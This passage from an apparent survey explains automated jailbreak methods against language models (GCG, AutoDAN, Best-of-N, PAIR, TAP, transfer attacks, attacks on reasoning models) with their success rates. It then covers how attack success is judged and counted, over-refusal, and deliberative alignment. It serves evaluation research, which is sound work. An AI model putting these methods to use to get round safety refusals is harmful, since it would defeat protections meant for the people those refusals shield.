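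AutoDAN needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients, so it can't run directly on a service that returns only text. Neither AutoDAN nor GCG is better on every model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues ran both on the same 50 requests. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 34% for GCG. On Llama 2-7B, AutoDAN never succeeded, while GCG reached 18%. They gave GCG 250 steps, half the original number, which may have lowered its success rates.

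### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed that an attacker doesn't need feedback on how close each attempt came. Their program scrambles some letters of the request, changes capitals at random and alters a few characters. "Tell me how the film ends" might become "tELl me hwo the fiLm enDs". The program sends this version to the model, and a classifier checks the response. The program repeats the process with new random versions until one succeeds or it reaches N attempts.

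Hughes and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain attempt succeeded for 0.6% of them. With random alterations, the success rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. They checked apparent successes by hand but counted any relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

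With 500 attempts per request, the altered versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the plain request on three models, so repetition alone doesn't explain these results. But when the researchers sent an altered prompt that had worked again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time. The alterations therefore help by varying the input, and many successes also depend on chance in how the model samples its response.

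The success rate rises quickly at first and then slowly, because some requests are much harder than others. If request i has a chance p_i of succeeding on each independent attempt, the expected share of n requests that succeed within N attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big]$$

If one request has a 10% chance of success per attempt and another has a 0.1% chance, their average chance of at least one success is 33% after 10 attempts, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. The easy request accounts for nearly all the early gains and the hard one for the later gains.

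Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve with a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. Using data from the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, finds that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at large N to the limited size of the datasets. Predictions far beyond the tested range are therefore doubtful, although this doesn't affect the measured rates.

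### PAIR and TAP

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from Chao, Robey and colleagues' *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), builds on the black-box loop described earlier. An attacker language model writes prompts, and a judge checks the target's responses. After each failure, the attacker receives the prompt, response and verdict, assesses what to improve and writes another prompt. Its context includes all its previous attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

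In the film example, the attacker model might first ask for the ending and get a refusal that mentions spoilers. It might then claim that everyone in its film club has already seen the film. PAIR can run several such conversations at once. Chao and colleagues ran 30 with up to three attempts each, or at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

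*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards off-topic variations before they reach the target. The target responds to the rest, the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

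With these settings and ten rounds, TAP can send about 340 queries per request (4 in the first round, 16 in the second and up to 40 in each of the other eight), but it usually finishes much sooner. On GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1.

Mehrotra and colleagues also removed the additions one at a time. With only one variation per prompt, the success rate fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to compensate. Without the off-topic check, it fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. Off-topic prompts can get high scores and push useful ones out of the ten that TAP keeps. The variations therefore accounted for most of the improvement in success, while the check mainly saved queries.

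### What each search needs and costs

| Method | Access | Feedback | Typical cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Probability of a chosen opening | 256,000 candidate checks |
| Soft tokens | Weights, gradients and the ability to insert embeddings | Probability of chosen text | One gradient calculation per step |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Token probabilities | Probability of a chosen opening | About 25,600 candidate checks in Nguyen and colleagues' test |
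| Best-of-N | Inputs and outputs | Success or failure | Up to 10,000 responses |
| PAIR | Inputs and outputs | Responses and a judge's verdict | Up to 90 responses, plus calls to the attacker and judge |
| TAP | Inputs and outputs | Responses and an evaluator's scores | Up to about 340 responses, plus calls to the attacker and evaluator |

Chao and colleagues compare PAIR's 90 queries with GCG's 256,000, but the two kinds of query require different amounts of computation. A GCG query only calculates the probability that the target's response begins with a short opening the attacker has already written. A PAIR query makes the target write a response of up to 150 tokens, and the attacker and judge models also have to run. PAIR still needs far less computation than GCG, but the gap is smaller than the gap in query counts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even attacks that draw the same number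 of responses can need very different amounts of computation.

### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker without access to a model's weights can run a white-box search on an open-weight model and send the result to the target. Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the open-weight Vicuna and Guanaco models, then tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. In the "any of several" column, a request counts as a success if at least one suffix worked.

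| Target | Plain request | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. That training could make the models share weaknesses, but it doesn't explain the result for Claude 1.

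Searching for longer doesn't always improve transfer. In one run, the suffix's success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while its loss on the models used in the search levelled off. The suffix had begun to fit quirks of those models. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) addresses transfer by running many short searches and choosing among their results, instead of running one long search.

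Readable prompts have transferred better than GCG's suffixes in later tests. Mehrotra and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna-13B and sent them to a newer version of GPT-4. TAP's worked in 7 of 49 cases and PAIR's in 8 of 47, but GCG's failed in all 50. The researchers suggest that developers may have updated their models against GCG, or that meaningful text transfers better, but the test doesn't show which explanation is right. Of 45 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4, 29 also worked on GPT-4 Turbo and 5 on Claude 3 Opus, but none worked on Llama 2.

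A transferred attack is usually a weaker test than a direct one, because the search received no feedback from the target model. If the attack fails, the target may be robust, or the attack may be too specific to the model it was optimized on.

### What has followed the early methods

Researchers have since changed almost every part of GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* lists successors that reword the chosen opening, penalise refusals, place the added tokens elsewhere in the prompt or train a model to generate suffixes. *TAO-Attack* (2026) considers the direction of a change first when ranking swaps, because GCG's estimate mixes direction with size and can favour a large change in a poor direction. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds randomness to the choice of swaps, because always taking the one that looks best can leave the search stuck on a mediocre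 suffix. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to guide the search, and aims to reduce the large amount of computation GCG needs.

Later work has extended the other methods too. *ForgeDAN* (2025) continues the evolutionary approach and describes AutoDAN-Turbo, which accumulates strategies across sessions. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) extends TAP by having the attacker model write as different personas. AI agents can now design the search algorithms, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that its agent-designed algorithms outperformed more than 30 published methods. A low success rate for GCG with its 2023 settings therefore doesn't show how well a model would resist a current attacker.

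### What changes when the target reasons

GCG and AutoDAN both assume that the first tokens a model writes are the start of its answer. With a reasoning model, the probability of an answer y* depends on every trace z that could come before it:

$$p(y^* \mid x') = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x')\, p(y^* \mid x', z)$$

There are far too many possible reasoning traces to sum over, so the attacker needs a substitute for this probability. The choice of substitute affects what the test measures.

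One option is to use the usual opening as the target for the start of the trace. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they used GCG to attack small models they had trained to reason about safety. They judged it infeasible to target the answer because a trace of over 1,000 tokens would come first and make the search much larger.

The GCG attack often disrupted the response format instead of producing a harmful final answer. Some responses put a harmful answer where the trace should be, then closed the trace and gave a safe answer. Others agreed at first, then immediately refused, and some kept reasoning without reaching an answer. In one model, about 31% of responses under GCG never closed the trace. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more computation or a better target text could make the attack stronger.

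Optimizing for an agreeing opening can distort a comparison between models, as an invented example shows. Suppose GCG makes that opening 90% likely on two models. The model without reasoning gives a harmful answer in two thirds of those cases, so the attack succeeds on 60% of attempts. The reasoning model starts its trace with the same opening but reconsiders and refuses in 19 of every 20 of those cases, so the attack succeeds on only 4.5%. Some of this gap is real protection, since reasoning let the model recover from a bad start. But the search optimized only the opening, and an attacker who optimized for a harmful final answer might close much of the gap. Geisler and colleagues' result on circuit breakers shows that changing the search objective can have a large effect even without reasoning.

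Zaremba and colleagues adapted soft tokens to aim at the answer. They first sampled traces from the model on a set of training problems, using different amounts of inference-time compute. They then optimised the soft tokens to make each sampled trace, followed by the answer the attacker wanted, as likely as possible:

$$\max_{s} \sum_{i} \log p(z_i, y_i^* \mid x_i, s)$$

Here x_i is a training problem, z_i a sampled trace, y_i* the attacker's answer and s the soft tokens. Finally, they tested the soft tokens on new problems, for which the model wrote its own traces.

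This objective is a reasonable substitute because the probability of one particular trace followed by the answer can't exceed the total probability of the answer, so raising it raises a lower bound on that total. But the bound may be far below the true value, since the model could reach the attacker's answer through many traces that the researchers didn't sample. The search also uses computation to make the model reproduce the sampled traces, although the attacker only needs the answer.

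More reasoning helped the models resist even this adapted attack on nearly all tasks. The tasks were math problems in which the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. They had a clear right answer and didn't test whether the model would refuse a harmful request, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Geisler and colleagues' objective could also target the answer if the judge scored only the text after the trace. Each step would then require complete traces, which takes a lot of computation. Their search cut sampled responses off at 128 tokens to reduce computation, and many reasoning models would still be generating the trace at that point.

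Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP suit reasoning models better because they score the finished response. Kim and colleagues gave PAIR's attacker and judge only the final answer, so the search still aimed at the attacker's goal. Zaremba and colleagues used a similar loop with up to 25 attempts. These searches take more compute on reasoning models, mainly because the target writes a reasoning trace for every query. They can still miss weaknesses because they test only the prompts that the attacker model or random alterations produce.

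*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps GCG's method of swapping tokens but changes the loss to make the model reason far longer than necessary. GCG's search procedure therefore still works on reasoning models, and the mismatch comes from its original objective. When researchers report that GCG rarely succeeds on a reasoning model, the result is hard to interpret unless they also state which part of the output the loss targeted and whether they tried targeting the answer.

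## How attack success is counted and when two rates can be compared

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of base requests for which an attack succeeds. It depends on how many responses the attacker may draw for each request, what the judge counts as a success, and which requests are in the test. A gap between a reasoning model and another model can come from differences in any of these rather than from the models themselves.

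### Requests, responses and attempts

The name suggests a share of attacks, but as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate usually means the share of goals an attacker achieves, with each base request setting one goal. For n requests and an attempt budget of K responses per request, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K} J(R_{ik};P_i)$$

Here R_ik is the k-th response the attacker draws for request P_i, and J is 1 if the judge counts that response as a success and 0 if not. This is a one-attempt rate when K is 1 and a best-of-K rate when K is larger, in which case a request counts as a success if at least one of its K responses does.

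Some benchmarks count attack success differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of responses that break a safety standard, while *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of altered prompts that work. The same results can give very different rates. If an attacker draws ten responses to each request and exactly one of the ten succeeds, the rate is 10% when researchers count responses and 100% when they count requests.

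Success rates are also ambiguous when an attack supplies several prompts. Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreak prompts, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests. The best single prompt has a success rate of 10%, but trying all ten on each request gives a rate of 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for both rates.

### How the attempt budget changes a gap

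If each attempt on a request independently succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. As in the Best-of-N formula, the chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Now take two models that differ only in p, which is 2% for every request on model A and 1% on model B.

| Attempts (K) | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
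| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 8.7 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 23.3 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 |

The gap peaks at about 25 points near 69 attempts and then shrinks, because the attacker eventually succeeds on almost every request with both models. Although each attempt is always twice as likely to succeed on Model A, a researcher who tested one attempt or 500 might conclude that the models were about equally robust. A researcher who tested 100 would report a large gap.

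Real requests also differ in difficulty, so a one-attempt rate doesn't determine a best-of-K rate. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while another always answers one request in 100 and never answers the rest. Both have a one-attempt rate of 1%. After 100 attempts per request, the first model's rate is 63% and the second's is still 1%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, a, is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If an attacker has already made m attempts per request, the rate after a larger number K is approximately

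$$\mathrm{ASR}_K \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{a}$$

For example, if a is 0.4 and the rate after 100 attempts is 60%, the predicted rate after 1,000 is 84%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate after 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a baseline method. The prediction holds only for the attack, target model, judge and set of requests used to collect the data.

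They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations used in Best-of-N at first succeeded less often than an attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. The ranking of two models can change in the same way, so comparing success rates at several numbers of attempts is more informative than comparing them at one.

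### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if the underlying quantities are sensible to compare (conceptual coherence) and each measured rate accurately reflects its underlying quantity (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of conceptual coherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues' attack, which changes the sampling settings but not the request, scored 89%, while GCG scored 31%. But they drew only one response per request for GCG. For their own attack, they drew 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge. If each response has even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical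 trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

To test the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance on others from almost zero to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts. The advantage therefore came from combining more varied responses with many attempts. A comparison of reasoning models could go wrong in the same way if the researchers sampled one model at a higher temperature than the other.

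A best-of-K rate also needs a baseline in which the attacker sends the plain request K times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature, for each of 160 plain requests. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little. But most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

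### How judges decide

The validity of a measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge, the method used to decide which responses count as successes. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. This is easy to run and reproduce, but a response can avoid every listed phrase and still be useless. If a user asks how a detective film ends and the model replies, "Endings are my favourite part of any film!", this judge counts the reply as a success even though it doesn't reveal the ending.

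Keyword matching is also sensitive to output length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the target model's token limit changed the measured rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens. That limit could cut a reasoning model off mid-trace, and a keyword judge might count the unfinished trace as a success because it contains no refusal. Researchers testing reasoning models also have to decide whether the judge should score the trace or only the answer.

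Another option is a classifier, a model fine-tuned to decide whether a response carries out the request. HarmBench includes one built on Llama 2 13B. Mazeika and colleagues propose testing classifiers on three difficult kinds of response: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text that answers a different request. Many earlier judges did poorly on these.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it receives written instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask such a model whether the response refuses (r, either 0 or 1), how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). The judge gives the last two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

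$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{s+c}{2}$$

Suppose the model answers the film question with "The culprit is someone close to the victim." The judge might record no refusal and rate the answer 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, which gives a score of (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. A response that confidently names the wrong culprit could score 1, because the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

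Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
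| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The keyword judge counted nearly two thirds of the failed attacks as successes (false positives), while Llama Guard counted most of the successful attacks as failures (false negatives).

Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT overstated it by about 0.01. The HarmBench classifier could still have misjudged many individual responses, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Its 26.8% false positive rate in Chao and colleagues' test also came from a different set of responses.

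In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on the same human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of the responses in one dataset, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. On a harder dataset with no outright refusals, humans had labelled as failures about a third of the successes reported by JailbreakBench's judge. JADES's developers built the first dataset, which might have favoured their judge, but JADES also did best on the second.

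Mu's test used only responses from models that answer without a reasoning trace, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the accuracy figures may not hold for reasoning models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges can do little better than chance when the attack or target model differs from those used to validate them. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that the attack success rates given by two judges differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 models can reason, so at least some of the models in the debate over reasoning and jailbreaks are hard to judge reliably.

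### How judge errors create a gap

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes contribute TPR × α to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR × (1 − α). With one response per request, the expected measured rate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

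Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can create a gap in measured attack success between two equally safe models, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose that for each model the true attack success rate is 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% |
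| Second model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Its mistakes on the first model are mostly failed attacks counted as successes, while on the second they are mostly successful attacks counted as failures. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy on each model wouldn't reveal this difference.

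A researcher who knows both error rates for each model can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first model and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second. Researchers need human labels for each model's responses to estimate these error rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report them.

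Judges' error rates do differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, it scored 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. Reasoning could cause the same problem if it changes the style or length of the answers. For example, a judge might misclassify a long, careful discussion of why a request is dangerous as help with the request.

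A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not apply to another. On a set of responses labelled by people, Maple and colleagues' judge caught 83.6% of the violating responses but also flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, the measured rate would be at least 37.9% even if every response were safe. But the benchmark's measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there than in the labelled set. The labelled set's error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's result.

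Allowing more attempts per request makes a false positive more likely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that counts 1% of failures as successes. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. An attack that never produced a harmful answer would then appear to succeed on about 40% of requests.

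### The same attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran their eight attacks on the same 50 requests and three small models, then applied three judges: a keyword judge, a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The last judge counted scores above 0.5 as successes. These are the average rates across the three models:

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style |
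|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranked first with the keyword judge and the classifier but last with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. In an earlier, similar case, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues reported for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4 and found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

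The classifier gave translation a far higher success rate than the StrongREJECT-style judge did, but gave nested fiction and persuasion far lower ones, so the judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier may handle stories badly or define success differently. Human labels for the same responses would be needed to tell which judge was right in each case. The StrongREJECT-style judge isn't a neutral reference, because its underlying model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search.

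Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many responses each attack could use per request. On Vicuna, nested fiction first scored 32% with one response, while repeated rewriting scored 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

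In another test, they sent Llama 2-7B each plain request 100 times. The success rate was 100% with the keyword judge, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the StrongREJECT-style judge, although all three had given 0% for a single attempt. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore produced some real successes, but the keyword judge roughly doubled the apparent effect.

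### Requests that are not harmful

The base requests can also make a rate invalid. Many papers use AdvBench, a set of 520 requests written by a language model, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG in 2023. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of these requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model trained to refuse that one topic would improve its score by almost 5 points. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 that leaves out near-duplicates.

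Later benchmarks were designed to fix such problems. HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 text-only and 110 with images. Some include background material that makes the answer hard to find with a search engine. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new. StrongREJECT has 313 requests with answers that a person could check, and in testing, the major companies' models refused these requests when they were made without a jailbreak.

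Some test sets include requests that a model may reasonably answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, the requests had succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering only one of the ten requests on political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of a weakness.

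Harmless requests also shrink a real gap. If a share h of the requests is harmless and both models always answer them, the measured rate is

$$h+(1-h)\,\alpha$$

where α is now the success rate on the harmful requests. Suppose α is 10% for one model and 20% for another, and h is 30%. The measured rates are 37% and 44%. The second model is twice as easy to jailbreak, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher. If one of the models refuses the harmless requests as well, it will look safer for the wrong reason.

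Two studies can also draw their valid requests from each category in different proportions, for example with more questions about fraud in one and more about weapons in the other. Their overall rates are then not directly comparable, though researchers can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the categories.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe".

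JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan to profit from a fake charity, and its partner asks for examples of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A model that just reacts to words about charity fraud will refuse both. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so a few refusals don't necessarily indicate a fault.

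Testing a model on plain harmless requests may still not reveal over-refusal caused by the jailbreak's form. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain harmful requests. The models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't decode. They may also have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Researchers could test for this by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests, as Wei and colleagues did with Claude v1.3.

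Comparing a reasoning model with another model requires both the attack success rate and the rate of refusing harmless requests for each. Suppose one model has an attack success rate of 5% and refuses 40% of harmless requests, while the other has an attack success rate of 10% and refuses 5% of harmless requests. The first model is harder to jailbreak, but perhaps because its developer made it refuse more of everything. If the first model is the reasoning model, the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps it recognise harm.

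### Confidence intervals

A test uses a limited number of requests, so its result would vary if researchers drew another set. For a measured rate p on n requests, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% interval is widest when p is 50%. It then extends about 14 points either way with 50 requests, 10 with 100 and 5.5 with StrongREJECT's 313. Souly and colleagues report a margin of 4.6 points for StrongREJECT because they use 90% confidence instead of 95%. They recommend combining the benchmark with larger tests to measure a model's overall robustness.

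The formula works badly near 0%, where its interval has almost no width. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, translation succeeded on none of the 50 requests with Qwen3-8B. If the true rate were 5.8%, a test of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of finding no successes, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high.

The gap between two success rates is more uncertain than either rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests against one model and 20 of 100 against another. If the researchers used separate sets of requests, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

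Testing both models on the same requests can reduce this uncertainty, because only the requests on which the models differ affect the gap. If b requests succeed only with the first model and c succeed only with the second, the margin is approximately

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 12 and c is 2, the same 10-point gap has a margin of about 7 points, and chance is a less likely explanation. If b is 25 and c is 15, the margin is still about 12 points. Readers can't work out the margin from the two overall rates, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for each request.

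Drawing more responses per request doesn't make up for having few requests. Nguyen and colleagues' 100 responses to each plain request give a good estimate for those 50 requests but not for others. They also didn't repeat their full experiment, and they don't claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

A confidence interval also doesn't account for the judge's errors. In the example with two equally safe models, the judge produced rates of 60% and 46%. With 313 separate requests for each model, the margin of error on that 14-point gap would be about 8 points, so the gap would look statistically significant. Adding requests would only make researchers more confident in this false difference, because it would narrow the margin without correcting the judge's errors.

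## The view that reasoning makes models harder to jailbreak

People who think reasoning protects a model base their argument on mismatched generalisation, which means that a model can process kinds of text its safety training didn't cover. Developers can't train a model on every disguise for a harmful request, but a disguised request breaks the same rule as the plain one. A model that has been given the rule and can check the request against it before answering should therefore be able to refuse even when the disguise is new.

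OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes this argument for the o1 models. It attributes many jailbreaks to two features of ordinary safety training. The model has to answer without time to work through difficult cases, and it has to infer the developer's rules from large sets of labelled examples because it never sees the rules.

OpenAI's example is a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks how to pay for a website without being traced by the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1's trace contains the decoded request, the policy on helping people break the law, and the conclusion that the user is trying to trick it. The model then refuses. Reasoning helped the model decode the request but also made it less likely to comply. Because OpenAI chose the example, it shows how the protection is meant to work but not how often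 it succeeds.

Zaremba and colleagues list the conditions for this to succeed. The model must distinguish instructions from other text in its prompt. Its developer must have written rules about what is allowed, and the model must have access to them. The model must also apply the rules correctly to cases unlike those in its training. They compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge, and argue only that judges do better with more time to think. They leave writing good laws to other research.

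The main alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the model, x an input, y the correct output, 𝓛 the loss, and 𝒯 the set of changes an attacker might make to the input. The developer has to choose 𝒯 in advance, and attackers then look for changes outside it. Reasoning doesn't require choosing such a set, and it tends to improve performance on ordinary inputs, while adversarial training often reduces that performance.

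### How deliberative alignment works

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The model writes reasoning traces and answers with a safety policy in its prompt, which covers only the category of the request, such as illicit behaviour or self-harm. OpenAI then trains the model on the good traces and answers, with the policy removed from the prompts.

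If s_i is the policy text for prompt x_i, and π_0 is the model before safety training, this procedure is roughly

$$(z_i,y_i)\sim\pi_0(z,y\mid s_i,x_i),\qquad \max_\theta\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(z_i,y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here z_i is a trace and y_i an answer. Suppose the policy forbids revealing a film's ending, even in fiction. When a user asks for a scene about the ending, the trace might read, "This is a story, but it would name the culprit, and the rule covers stories." To make that trace likely without the policy in the prompt, the model has to store the rule in its weights.

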